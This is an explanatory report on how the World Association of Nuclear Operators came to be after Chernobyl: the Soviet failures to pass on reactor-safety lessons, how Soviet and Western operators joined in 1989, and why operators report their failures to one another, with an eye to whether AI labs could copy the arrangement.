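# WANO and the Sharing of Nuclear Safety Information Between Operators After Chernobyl, and Whether AI Labs Could Copy It

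## Nuclear operators, regulators and the Chernobyl accident

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) is a private, non-profit association of the companies and state bodies that run nuclear power plants. According to WANO's *Our history*, it has more than 125 members, which operate more than 460 reactors. Members send one another reports of what has gone wrong at their plants and inspect each other's plants in confidence. People concerned with artificial intelligence ask about WANO because Soviet and Western operators founded it together in 1989, when their governments still had little trust in each other, and the companies building the most capable AI systems today are also based in rival states.

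Nuclear operators founded WANO in response to the explosion at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986. Engineers and officials in the Soviet nuclear industry had known for years about faults that helped destroy the reactor, but the crew at the controls did not know about them.

### Who answers for a reactor's safety

An operator is the company or state body that runs a plant and employs the people in its control room. A designer draws up the reactor, works out how it will behave when something fails, and uses that analysis to set the crew's operating limits and instructions. A regulator is the government body that licenses the plant and can order changes or shut it down. Under international practice accepted by most nuclear countries, the operator has final responsibility for safety, whatever the designer and regulator have approved.

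The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, is outside this chain. Its members are states, of which there were 112 according to *International Response To Nuclear Power Reactor Safety Concerns* (1985), a study by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. The agency writes safety standards and sends experts to plants when a government invites them, but it cannot make anyone comply. According to GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety* (1991), nuclear countries still had not agreed to make any safety standard compulsory five years after Chernobyl, and the United States was among the states that regarded compulsory standards as an infringement of sovereignty.

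In the Soviet Union, the roles of operator, designer and regulator were not clearly separated. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) gives the fullest account. It is a report by the agency's advisory group of nuclear experts, and it reprints the findings of a commission that the Soviet regulator set up in 1990. The Ministry of Power ran the Chernobyl plant, while the Ministry of Intermediate Sized Machinery was responsible for the reactor's design and fuel. Until 1984, the state committee that supervised nuclear safety was a division of the ministry responsible for the design. The plants needed clearance from the design organisations for every important decision, but those organisations bore no responsibility for the results. The commission concluded that the country had dangerous facilities for which nobody was responsible.

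In this report, an event is an unplanned occurrence at a plant that matters for safety, such as a stuck valve or a cracked pipe. A near miss is an event that caused no serious harm but could have if circumstances had been slightly different. Operating experience is the record of how plants have behaved, including events and near misses, and the lessons people draw from it.

The main reason to pool operating experience is that nearly all the rare failures an operator could learn from happen at other operators' plants. By June 1984 the world had about 300 nuclear plants, with some 3,100 years of operation between them. If a fault occurs once in a thousand reactor-years, an operator with two reactors would expect to wait 500 years to see it, but it would occur about every three years across the 300 plants.

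### Three Mile Island and the founding of INPO

American utilities learnt this from their own accident in March 1979, when a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. The crew misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted.

*International Response to Nuclear Power Reactor Safety Concerns* (Mendelowitz, 1986), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on behalf of the General Accounting Office, describes two incidents similar to the Three Mile Island accident, one at a Swiss plant in 1974 and one at an Ohio plant in 1977. In both cases the staff solved the problem before it did serious damage. The US regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had information on the Ohio incident, but the operators of Three Mile Island did not know about it, even though it had happened less than two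 years before their own accident.

US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. INPO belongs to the industry and is separate from the regulator. The utilities meant it to collect event reports from all American plants, identify those that mattered to other plants and send the lessons to the people who ran the reactors. It was also meant to inspect plants and improve training. Its plant ratings later affected owners' insurance premiums. World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO* describes INPO as the model for many of WANO's programmes.

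Nothing comparable happened in the Soviet Union. The IAEA's director general wrote in his foreword to the advisory group's report that the Soviet industry had not acted on the lessons of Three Mile Island. The first lesson he named was the systematic study of operating experience.

### What the Soviet industry knew before Chernobyl

Chernobyl's Unit 4 was an RBMK, a Soviet design that uses water to cool the fuel and graphite to keep the chain reaction going. The water also absorbs neutrons, the particles that carry the reaction, so under some conditions the reaction sped up when the water boiled into steam, which made more steam.

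The other weakness was in the control rods, which a crew lowers into the core to absorb neutrons and slow or stop the reaction. Each of the main rods had a length of graphite beneath it. When a crew pulled a rod all the way out, 1.25 metres of water stood in the channel below the graphite. When the rod started down again, the graphite pushed that water aside. Because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, the reaction at the bottom of the core rose before it fell. Engineers call this a positive scram (a scram is an emergency shutdown). The rods took 18 seconds to insert fully.

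How bad the effect could get depended heavily on how many rods were already partly in the core. The operating rules measured this as a margin, counted in equivalent rods, and told crews to shut the reactor down if it fell to 15. Calculations made after the accident, which the Soviet commission cites, show what the number really governed:

| Margin when the crew orders a shutdown | Effect of the rods |
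|---|---|
| About 30 rods | They cut the reaction strongly |
| About 15 rods | They have only a weak braking effect in the first six seconds |
| 7 rods | They speed the reaction up for the first eight seconds |

The crews knew the limit of 15, but they thought its purpose was to keep power evenly spread through the very large core, as the operating procedures described it. Nobody had told them that below the limit, an emergency shutdown might raise the reactor's power instead of reducing it. They also could not easily monitor the margin, because the computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes for each calculation.

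On the night of the accident, the crew was testing whether a turbine that had lost its steam supply could briefly keep powering the reactor's pumps as it slowed down. The reactor's power fell far below the level in the test plan. Xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, was building up in the core, so the crew withdrew almost all of the control rods to keep the reaction going, and went ahead with the test. The engineer at the reactor controls then pressed the shutdown button, for a reason the Soviet commission could not establish, and within seconds a power surge destroyed the reactor. The advisory group was not certain what set off the surge, but judged that the control rods were probably a decisive factor.

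Two earlier warnings bear directly on how safety information was shared. One came on 30 November 1975, when fuel was damaged at Unit 1 of the Leningrad plant, the first RBMK to be built, and radioactivity escaped. Like the crew at Chernobyl, the crew there had been running with a margin well below 15 rods. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in one fuel channel. But in 1976 the ministry responsible for the design set up a commission, which evidently understood that the problem lay in the reactor itself, since it recommended work towards a faster shutdown system. The industry had still not carried out the recommendations when Chernobyl exploded. According to the Soviet commission on Chernobyl, nobody told those in charge of operating the other RBMK plants the real causes of the Leningrad accident. The advisory group likewise found that the staff at Chernobyl did not know the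 nature and causes of that accident, and blamed a lack of communication between the operating organisations.

The second warning came late in 1983, when engineers starting up a new reactor at Ignalina, in Soviet Lithuania, measured the positive scram. Engineers measured the same effect in the same weeks during the start-up of Chernobyl's Unit 4. Unlike the first warning, the Ignalina finding was shared. In February 1984 the design institute wrote to the other organisations concerned and to every plant with an RBMK, saying that it intended to limit the number of rods a crew could withdraw completely to 150, with the rest at least half a metre into the core. The limit never entered the operating procedures. "Apparently the matter was forgotten," the IAEA group wrote. The plants' staff got no explanation of why the limit had been proposed.

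Even if the plants had adopted the limit, it might not have been enough. The Soviet commission worked out that a crew could have obeyed it with a margin of only three to five rods. The more useful proposals were to redesign the rods and to analyse how the reactor behaved in abnormal conditions, but these were not carried out either. Many people seem to have believed that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never arise.

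These are different failures, and a body for sharing safety information has to deal with both. In the Leningrad case, the people who had the true account did not pass it on. After Ignalina, a letter went out, but it did not explain to a control-room crew what could happen to them, and no one checked whether the plants had acted on it. A system that only forwarded documents would have solved the Leningrad problem but done little about the Ignalina one.

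The commission thought that the crew might have acted differently had they understood the danger. Its view should be treated with some caution, because it worked for the Soviet regulator and its report lays most of the blame on the designers. The advisory group accepted much of that case but still called critical actions by the crew "most ill judged", above all the decision to change the test on the spot. The crew also broke a limit that they knew about, though such a limit is much easier to bend on a difficult night if operators think it concerns the even spread of power than if they know the emergency shutdown depends on it. Both bodies agree that operators and designers had failed to exchange important safety information.

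Soviet authorities continued to withhold information after the explosion. By early June 1986, reports to the Soviet government's inquiry had identified some of the design defects. In August, Soviet scientists presented the accident to an IAEA meeting in Vienna as an extremely improbable series of violations by the crew, and did not mention the defect in the control rods. Western analysts, who could not explain the published figures without another mechanism, appear to have been the first to suggest the positive scram publicly. Soviet experts acknowledged it in 1987.

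### Reporting between governments

Two international channels for reporting nuclear incidents existed in 1986. The Nuclear Energy Agency, which belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and then had 24 industrialised member countries, had run an incident reporting system on trial since 1980. The IAEA had been building a wider one since 1983, meant to include the Eastern bloc and developing countries as well. The two bodies now manage a single system, which had 37 participating countries in 2022. The IAEA dates this system from 1980, the year the Nuclear Energy Agency's trial began.

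The older system was good on paper. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning the Operation of a Nuclear Power Plant Incident Reporting System* called for a short report within a month of an incident and, usually, a detailed one within three months, with possible causes and lessons learned. The secretariat was to forward each report within three working days. The reporting criteria covered incidents that came close to being near misses. Helping the utilities was one of the system's stated aims.

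But the reports travelled between national authorities. Each arrived marked "restricted", and the authority that received it decided who else in the country could see it for official purposes. If the reporting country marked a report "confidential", only people and organisations on a fixed list could have it, and any wider circulation needed that country's consent. The IAEA's system was much the same. According to the IAEA, national authorities judged which events were important enough to report, only participating countries received the reports, and the national body in charge was usually the regulator. In October 1990 a British minister still declined to publish the reports his department had received, saying they might not be public in the countries they came from (Hansard, 1990).

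So a lesson from one control room had to pass through that plant's regulator, an international secretariat and a second regulator before it could reach a control room in another country, and any of them could fail to pass it on. Judging by these rules, plant staff probably got little out of the arrangement, though some regulators no doubt shared more than others. But even within the United States, information about the Ohio incident had failed to get from the regulator to another plant.

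The Soviet Union was not part of this exchange of information. The US regulator's files for 1971 to August 1984 recorded 2 significant and 149 potentially significant incidents at foreign reactors, and Mendelowitz told the Senate that there was no information from the Soviet bloc. By 1985 the Soviet Union had agreed to take part in the IAEA's incident reporting system. US officials were hesitant to join at the time, partly because it might duplicate the OECD's system and partly because, as GAO reported, they thought it unfair to hand over the results of costly analysis without getting something in return. The United States had agreed to join by early May 1986, within two weeks of the Chernobyl explosion.

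Even full Soviet membership might have changed little. A report on the Leningrad accident would have had to come from the Soviet state, which had already blamed the damage on a manufacturing defect and had not told its own plants the real cause.

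## How Soviet and Western operators formed one association

In 1989 Soviet operators joined WANO, an association that nuclear operators themselves had set up to exchange safety information. Planning began in Paris in October 1987, about a year and a half after the Chernobyl explosion, and the members signed the charter in Moscow on 15 May 1989.

### From Paris to Moscow

Zack Pate ran INPO in those years and later chaired WANO. He described the Paris meeting to American regulators in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Commission Meeting with World Association of Nuclear Operators* (2002). Senior executives came from 29 countries, and nearly all agreed that the industry needed an international safety organisation. They had a working model in INPO, which American utilities had been running for eight years.

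A utility chairman and a government minister hosted the Moscow meeting. Lord Marshall chaired the Central Electricity Generating Board, Britain's largest utility. Nikolai Lukonin headed the ministry of atomic energy that the Soviet Union had set up in the summer of 1986, after the accident. *Nuclear power performance & safety* (Bennett, Fischer and Nechaev, 1987) records that he was one of the officials who gave a press conference on the Soviet nuclear programme in Vienna on 30 September 1987, shortly before the Paris meeting. Marshall became WANO's first chairman and held the post until 1993. Lukonin became its first president, a position that Pate described as honorary.

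The Soviet Union had no power company separate from the state, so it had no company chairman to represent it. Its nuclear operator was a ministry, and according to Nuclear Engineering International, the government merged it in 1989 with the ministry that had been responsible for the RBMK's design. So although WANO was a private association of operators, it dealt with the Soviet state from the start.

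Accounts of the attendance in Moscow differ. The Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms* cites the organisers as saying that nearly all of the 150 authorities running nuclear plants in 31 countries had come to sign. The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Experts Unite to Prevent Future Accidents* (1989) also gives 150 authorities and 31 countries. Another figure is about 140 delegates from 29 countries. The gap may be smaller than it looks, since "nearly all" of 150 could be 140, and 31 may be the number of countries with nuclear plants rather than the number represented at the meeting. Someone may also have carried the 29 over from the Paris meeting. On any of these counts, almost every nuclear operator in the world took part.

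Marshall told the opening session that the world would have been better off if the utilities had done this years earlier, and that it was "sad that we have needed accidents to persuade us."

### What the members signed

Fred Petersen, president of the Omaha Public Power District in Nebraska, was one of the signatories. *Fort Calhoun Station* (Lukowski, 2017), a history of the district's nuclear plant, describes their promise to share information about running their plants safely and reliably, including detailed accounts of mishaps and other departures from normal operation. The Christian Science Monitor reported more practical aims: faster exchange of information on the design and operation of reactors, a database that all the utilities could use, and direct contact between the staff of different plants.

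The second promise was a large one because the Soviet industry had not told even its own RBMK crews what had really happened in the Leningrad accident of 1975. Now its operators were promising to give foreigners detailed accounts of such events. The direct contacts between staff mattered too, because an engineer who can question the people who had the problem is less likely to be left with a bare instruction, like the one the RBMK plants got after the Ignalina measurements.

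WANO was not set up to regulate, advise governments or lobby. It could not license or close a plant, so it had no power to punish an operator that reported a fault. Joining did not oblige operators to let inspectors in, either. Pate told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that peer reviews were not one of WANO's original programmes. In May 1989 the members agreed to exchange information and visit each other, which was much easier to sign up to than a system of inspection would have been.

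Although the new body was barred from lobbying, both newspapers reported that it was meant to improve the industry's public image as well as to prevent accidents. These aims were compatible as long as operators believed that the only lasting way to improve the image was to have no more accidents. They could conflict over a critical report on a particular plant, which would help other operators but embarrass the plant's owner if it became public.

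### Four regional centres

The founders divided the work between regional centres in Atlanta, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo, with a small office in London to coordinate them. Each centre had its own governing board. By 2002 each also supplied three members to WANO's overall governing board, which elected the chairman, so Moscow had as many seats there as Atlanta or Paris.

Pate told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that the regional arrangement had been invaluable in overcoming barriers of culture and language. A Soviet plant could deal with an office in Moscow that worked in its language and knew its industry.

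The regions also grouped plants by reactor type. In 2002, every member of the Moscow centre with a plant running or under construction had a Russian-designed one. Finland belonged to it because one of its two plants was Russian-designed. Romania had built a Canadian reactor and chose Atlanta, Canada's centre. China belonged to Paris because it had French technology and to Tokyo because it was in Asia. Grouping by design makes technical sense because a fault in one reactor, such as a problem with an RBMK's control rods, is most urgent for operators of the same design.

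The structure probably helped politically as well, though this is an inference and the founders are not on record as saying so. It spared Soviet plants from sending accounts of their failures to an office in a Western capital, and American utilities didn't have to answer to Moscow. The Americans also got to keep INPO. As Pate put it, "we basically married WANO and INPO". WANO's Atlanta centre moved into INPO's building and shared many of INPO's services, and American utilities got credit in WANO for taking part in INPO's programmes.

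The regional structure left WANO with a weak centre. London could coordinate the regions but had little standing to press one of them to do better. By 2002 WANO had decided to put a managing director there with more ability to "support and challenge the regions", in Pate's words, and WANO says it strengthened the London office again in 2013. A strong headquarters might have worked better from the start, but the founders had no obvious place to put one in 1989. Soviet members would have seen a headquarters in Atlanta as American, and one in Moscow would have been at least as awkward for everyone else.

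### The exchange visits

The charter's promise of direct contact between staff took effect within months. In August 1989 an exchange linked Catawba, a Duke Power plant in South Carolina, with Zaporizhzhia in Soviet Ukraine. Bill Lee, Duke Power's chairman, had led the founding of INPO, and after the accident he travelled to Ukraine to help plan the recovery at Chernobyl. *The Zaporozhye ISFSI* (Marcelli and Smith, 2002) reports that he became friends there with Vladimir Bronnikov, who later ran Zaporizhzhia. Their friendship probably contributed to the pairing, though this is not certain.

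The friendship was useful later. After the Soviet Union broke up, Zaporizhzhia could no longer count on sending its spent fuel to Russia. By the summer of 1993 several of its storage pools were full, and the plant was using a nearly finished reactor unit as an emergency store. Bronnikov asked Lee for help, and a team of Duke engineers arrived in late August. The work that followed was done under a commercial contract, not a WANO programme, and it took eight years to put the first fuel into dry storage. But without it Zaporizhzhia, the largest nuclear plant in Europe, might have had to shut down.

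In the summer of 1992 WANO sponsored an exchange between the Hatch plant in Georgia and Smolensk, about 350 km west of Moscow, where three RBMKs were running. Nuclear News' *The Hatch-Smolensk exchange* lists the Americans who spent the week of 27 July at Smolensk: the plant's managers of operations, maintenance support, engineering support, training and emergency preparedness, and health physics and chemistry, and its coordinator of nuclear fuels and contracts. A member of WANO's Atlanta centre went with them. Six years earlier, people in the West had been trying to work out from published figures why an RBMK had exploded. The exchange let Hatch's operations manager talk in person to the people who did his job at an RBMK station.

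Staff from the San Onofre nuclear plant in California and the Balakovo plant on the Volga exchanged visits in 1993, with the Americans going first. In November, five people from Balakovo and a WANO official from Moscow spent five days in California discussing safety, training, daily operations and the role of the American regulator with their counterparts. A spokesman for San Onofre's operator said in the Los Angeles Times' *Russian Group Visits San Onofre Facility* that the purpose was a technical exchange, not an evaluation of the plant. He also said he thought the visitors' training techniques were probably ten years behind.

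Pavel Ipatov, Balakovo's director, was most impressed by San Onofre's programme for finding the root cause of a malfunction, the failure that set off the others. "We would like to have that at our site," he said. His interest made sense given how the Soviet industry had explained the Leningrad accident.

Fort Calhoun, the Omaha company's plant, had its first Soviet visitors in September 1991, when the director of WANO's Moscow centre came with a translator and watched an INPO evaluation. In 1994 Victor Sapronov, director of the Khmelnytskyi plant in Ukraine, brought six colleagues for ten days. They saw every part of the plant's operations and held technical discussions with its managers. Lukowski reports that Sapronov thought the reactor and main components were the same as his own plant's and almost everything else was different. Khmelnytskyi had 5,500 employees but needed only 1,200 to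 run the plant. The others did jobs around the town, such as at the hotel and the swimming pool, because the plant governed the town and also heated it. When the reactor stopped for refuelling, the town had no heat or hot water.

That detail matters for safety, and an event report might easily leave it out. A manager who knows that the town will go cold if he shuts the reactor down has a reason to keep it running that his American counterpart does not have. Six more people from Khmelnytskyi came in December 1995. They toured maintenance, operations and the training simulator, and asked how the company dealt with the public.

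Sapronov praised his hosts for answering all his questions fully. His praise is slightly less reliable because he was a guest and his words appeared in the company's own newsletter. Ipatov's request for a particular programme is better evidence that the visits taught people something. The visits were still limited, because a host could show guests a well-run training centre and say little about a recent near miss.

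By late 1995, managers or chief engineers from every nuclear plant in Eastern Europe (the Soviet Union's former allies, not Russia or Ukraine) had visited a Western plant, and Westerners had visited their plants in return. This involved few plants, because only four of those countries, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia, were still running Soviet-designed reactors. It was still a large change from the years up to August 1984. According to Mendelowitz, the US regulator's files on foreign incidents contained nothing from the Soviet bloc for that period.

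### Why the Soviet side agreed

Glasnost, Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of greater openness in Soviet public life, must be part of the reason Soviet operators could join an association with Western ones. An industry that had hidden the cause of an accident from its own control-room operators could hardly have promised detailed reports to Americans unless the political leadership had become more relaxed about secrecy.

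But Soviet interest in cooperation came before much of the openness of glasnost. At the IAEA's meeting in August 1986, the scientist Valeriy Legasov said that his country wanted international cooperation to make its plants safer, according to *Programs to Improve Nuclear Power Safety Around the World*. At the same meeting, the Soviet delegation blamed the crew and left out the defect in the control rods. Soviet officials evidently wanted help from abroad while they were still unwilling to say what had gone wrong. Glasnost can explain why the government let the industry join WANO, but the industry needed its own reasons to join.

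One Soviet motive was the fear of losing reactors. A Soviet author writing in the IAEA Bulletin (1990) described an "emotional explosion" after Chernobyl that turned the public sharply against nuclear power. The country had 46 reactors in operation at the end of 1989 and 26 under construction. In April 1989 Boris Semenov, a former senior official of the Soviet atomic energy authority, said that the planned growth in nuclear output had been cut by more than half, and that public opinion was pressing the authorities to close plants or stop building them. NZPA-AP's *Nuclear production up* reported these remarks and his assurance that official policy on nuclear power had not changed. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the government cancelled two more reactors at Chernobyl and halted the expansion of all similar plants that same month, less than four weeks before the Moscow meeting.

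Western operators had much the same worry, which is a large part of why the two sides could agree. Both could see that another accident anywhere would hurt them, whether or not they trusted each other's governments. After a Soviet delegation toured American plants in October 1987, the chairman of the US regulator said that "our accident is their accident; their accident is our accident", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Visitors Say Their Own Standards Must Be Improved*. The Soviet industry more likely joined WANO in the hope of preventing another accident, which it might not have survived, than to calm its own public. Nobody in these reports gives public reassurance as the motive, and a body that works in confidence is poorly suited to that purpose.

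The other reason was access to Western practice. Soviet officials were asking for it in 1986, and the headline on the 1987 tour suggests they were willing to admit publicly that their own standards had to improve. The visitors to California admired skills that operators have and governments mostly lack, such as how to train a crew or trace a malfunction to its source. The US energy secretary saw this too. His letters of October 1989, published by the Department of Energy (1989), show that he wanted the main exchange on operational safety to run between INPO or the utilities and the people responsible for Soviet plants.

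The later visits are weaker evidence about the decision, because Ipatov and Sapronov spoke after the Soviet Union had dissolved, when their plants had fewer alternatives to Western help than a Soviet ministry had in 1989. Insider accounts also come largely from people who were proud of the result. WANO commissioned its own history from the historian Philip Cantelon, who interviewed 27 of its key figures, according to History Associates (2016).

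The Soviet operators probably joined mainly because they feared for the industry's future and wanted Western methods, and glasnost allowed them to act on both motives. The terms also helped, because the Soviet side got a centre in Moscow and the presidency, and could learn from Western plants without submitting its own to a foreign inspector.

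## Why an operator would report its failures to others

Fear for the industry's future and a wish for Western methods may explain why Soviet operators joined WANO, but not why any member would report its own mistakes. An operator already knows about its own near miss, so it learns nothing by reporting it. The report helps other plants and could embarrass the operator if it leaks. An operator that cares only about its own interests will still report if it expects that an accident at somebody else's plant would hurt it too.

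### Shared exposure

An accident at one plant harms every other operator. The public turns against nuclear power, regulators impose costly new requirements on plants that had no part in the accident, and governments shut down reactors or cancel planned ones.

This exposure is greater when a country can do without the industry. Taylor and Wolak (2012) compare American nuclear plants with American banks in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*. There are other ways to make electricity, so a government can respond to an accident by giving up nuclear power, as several European countries decided to do after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. Wall Street faced a political backlash after the 2008 financial crisis, but the belief that the economy needs banks limited the damage to the industry. Taylor and Wolak conclude that nuclear operators have a reason banks lack to discourage one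 another's risk-taking.

Researchers have measured the effect in the chemical industry. Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* reports that the share prices of companies with related operations fell within days of each accident, no matter who was at fault. The falls became much smaller after the industry started a voluntary safety programme, so companies' exposure to each other's accidents can shrink.

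Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the best-known account of shared exposure among nuclear operators. Its title echoes a speech that Walter McCarthy, chief executive of Detroit Edison, gave to the heads of other nuclear utilities after Three Mile Island. "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee," he told them (a licensee is a company licensed to run a reactor). Officials told Rees that each utility used to behave like an "island unto itself", according to *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of the US commission's report on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The chapter also says Rees thought the industry had united partly against the threat from its own unsafe members.

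An accident at one utility could always have harmed the others, but the utilities acted on that risk only after an accident happened. An operator's incentive to report therefore depends on the loss it believes it faces, and that belief can fade in years without a major accident. At WANO's 2003 general meeting in Berlin, its chairman, Hajimu Maeda, was already warning of a "loss of motivation to learn from others", Nuclear Engineering International reported.

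INPO did not cooperate with Rees. According to Stoneturn Consultants' *From Three Mile Island to the Future* (2011), he got INPO's documents from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility subject to freedom-of-information law. His favourable verdict on INPO is therefore harder to dismiss as the industry's own story. But his evidence is American, and American utilities share a regulator and a national public. An accident affects operators in different countries less evenly. After Fukushima, some European governments turned against nuclear power, while American plants kept running.

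In *Industry self-regulation*, Gunningham and Rees (1997) argue that an industry can sometimes police itself effectively, and that economics has largely overlooked this because it studies individuals more than groups. They also examine "industrial morality", roughly an industry's shared sense of how its members ought to behave. A plant manager may report a stuck valve because competent people in his trade do so, without working out whether it benefits him. That leaves the question of how much he would report out of self-interest alone.

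### When reporting pays

The following condition is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. Reporting pays when

D × S > q × K + g

where

- D is the fall in the yearly chance of an accident elsewhere that the report brings about
- S is the loss such an accident would cause the reporting operator
- q is the chance that the report leaks
- K is the harm to the operator if it does
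- g is the advantage the report hands to competitors.

Suppose a report lowers the chance of a serious accident elsewhere by one in ten thousand (D = 0.0001), and such an accident would cost the reporting operator $5 billion. The report is then worth $500,000 to it. If the chance of a leak is 1% and a leak would cost $20 million, the expected cost is $200,000, and the operator should report. The result is easy to overturn:

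| Case | Gain from reporting | Expected cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of a leak, no advantage to competitors | $500,000 | $200,000 | +$300,000 |
| 5% chance of a leak, no advantage to competitors | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | −$500,000 |
| 1% chance of a leak, $1 million advantage to competitors | $500,000 | $1,200,000 | −$700,000 |

With these numbers, a competitive advantage worth more than $300,000 is enough to keep the operator quiet. The sums cover one year. A lesson that stays useful for ten years is worth more, but a competitor's advantage may last as long.

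D is the hardest quantity to judge. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, the presidential commission on Three Mile Island noted that the relief valve failure central to the accident had happened eleven times before at other plants, and that the industry had not shared this experience. Each of those plants' owners would have had good reason to think that reporting its own stuck valve was unlikely to save another company's reactor. One such failure looks like a maintenance problem, and the pattern appears only when someone compares several reports. An operator that decides case by case will therefore tend to undervalue its reports, which is a good argument for reporting routinely.

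The condition also leaves out the gain to other operators. If a hundred others each stood to lose $5 billion, the report in the example would be worth $50 million to them in total, but the sender counts only its own $500,000. If reporting would lose it $1 million in competitive advantage, it would keep quiet, even though the report would be worth fifty times that to the others. Maitland (1985), in *The Limits of Business Self-Regulation*, gives this as the reason industries do too little to police themselves. The benefits are public goods, which companies enjoy whether or not they contributed.

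### What competition changed

For most operators in 1989, g was close to zero. According to FindLaw, a legal reference site, utilities had historically held legal monopolies over their territories, and regulators controlled the rates of those that were privately owned. A utility with a monopoly does not lose customers because a plant in the next state runs better. East and West also had no common electricity market, so Duke Power could show Soviet engineers how it trained its crews without losing sales.

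In the oil industry, g is larger. *Changing Business as Usual* proposed a body like INPO for offshore drilling, but warned that companies might resist it for fear of revealing their technology to competitors. Rex Tillerson, who then ran ExxonMobil, told the commission that "safety is not proprietary", though he also seemed to doubt that every part of INPO would suit his industry. The Oil & Gas Journal added that oil executives who act together have to worry more about antitrust law than regulated utilities do.

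American nuclear operators soon faced competition too. White (1996) described plans to end the utilities' monopoly on selling electricity, and over the following years about half of the country's reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to companies that sold at market prices. Taylor and Wolak worried about the effect on safety. Running a reactor costs about $15 per megawatt-hour, and the wholesale price was usually $50 to $60, but in Texas in the summer of 2011 it reached $3,000. At such prices, an owner might be tempted to keep running a reactor whose safety was in doubt.

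The evidence on the plants' safety is more reassuring. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared reactors that were sold with those that were not, and found that safety improved after the sales. Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai, in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019), corrected what they saw as faults in studies that use emergency shutdowns to measure safety. They found a much smaller effect, which was indistinguishable from chance in the data before 2008. Hausman (2019) replied to their criticisms in *Comment*. They disagree about whether competition made plants safer or left them about as safe as before, but neither side found that plants became less safe.

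None of this measures whether operators became less willing to report, and they may not have, because of how electricity markets work. Taylor and Wolak point out that plants with higher running costs, such as gas-fired ones, usually set the market price, and that a reactor sells whatever it can produce. If a rival's report helps a reactor avoid a week's outage, the reactor's owner earns more that week, but the rival still sells all its own electricity at nearly the same price. If this inference is right, g stayed small even between American competitors. AI labs offer rival products to the same customers, so they can't assume that g would be small for them.

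Most WANO members also remained too far apart to compete. At the Berlin meeting, Mike Tuckman of Duke Power described how his company had benefited from the experience of EDF, the French state utility, with cracked reactor vessel heads. EDF had no business in the Carolinas to lose by sharing that experience. British Energy had more reason to be guarded, since it was close to insolvency in a deregulated market, but one of its directors told the same meeting that the company was a "fourth quartile performer".

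Operators also merged as competition increased, which probably strengthened the incentive to report. The United States had 45 nuclear operators in 1995 and 25 by early 2012. A company with ten plants loses more from a national shutdown than a company with one, so its S is larger. It can also pass lessons between its own plants without helping a competitor.

### The member that stays silent

A member of WANO that sends no reports still receives everyone else's, which economists call free riding. The value of the reports it receives is therefore not part of the condition above. An operator can think highly of WANO and read everything it sends out, yet have no selfish reason to contribute. WANO uses the term "silent unit" for a reactor from which it receives no event report in a year.

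An exchange can survive free riding, because an operator for which the condition holds benefits from reporting even when nobody else reports. The danger comes from members for which the condition doesn't hold, perhaps because they own one small plant or fear a leak more than most. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* notes that free riding can lead companies to leave a voluntary body and eventually cause it to collapse.

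Sharing reports only with members that submit their own would work badly for safety warnings, though it would work well for trade secrets. A silent operator that misses a warning is more likely to have an accident, and because of shared exposure, that accident would also harm the members that cut it off. They therefore have a strong reason not to carry out the threat, and the silent operator knows it. Sig Berg, WANO's managing director, told the Berlin meeting that "if a member is not participating in WANO, we should be concerned", which suggests that he wanted to bring such members back. Expelling a silent member has the same flaw. The American Chemistry Council can expel companies that break its safety code, but according to *Changing Business as Usual*, later analysis attributed more of the code's success to pressure from other executives than to the threat of expulsion.

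The threat of regulation is more credible, at least within one country. Stoneturn Consultants, drawing on Rees, note that American utilities founded INPO partly to avoid stricter rules from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Voluntary schemes can fail badly when a government holds off regulating. *Changing Business as Usual* gives the example of toxic coal ash. US utilities opposed regulation, then undertook to manage the ash under their own plan. The federal environmental regulator did not step in, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

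WANO could not rely on such a threat because there was no international regulator to make it. Barkenbus and Forsberg (1995) judged in *Internationalizing Nuclear Safety* that the new international convention on nuclear safety amounted to little more than technical assistance. National regulators could still press their own operators, but in 1989 the Soviet operator was itself a ministry. Fear of the regulator can also discourage reporting. An operator that expects a leaked report to lead to a shutdown order has a larger K, and so more reason to keep quiet.

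The remaining reason is pressure from other chief executives, which INPO has used very effectively. Once a year its president meets privately with the heads of the utilities and shows them every plant's grade, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The head of a company with a plant graded 4 has to explain himself at the meeting. One chief executive called this "management by embarrassment" and said nobody in the room wanted his peers to see him as a poor performer.

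Even peer pressure has needed a regulator's help. In December 1984 INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees were asleep on the job. Further inspections and stern letters did not resolve the problems. After the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down, a panel convened by INPO condemned the company's plan for restarting it, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs. Peer pressure had worked, but it took more than three years.

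WANO had a harder task than INPO because its members were scattered across the world, while the American executives all ran the same kind of business and could fit into one room. Peer pressure also works only on what peers can see. WANO can count the reports each plant sends, so other operators can shame a plant that sends none into sending something. But if the plant reports a few harmless faults and leaves out its worst near miss, they can't tell from the count.

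## Event reports: what is sent and what is done with it

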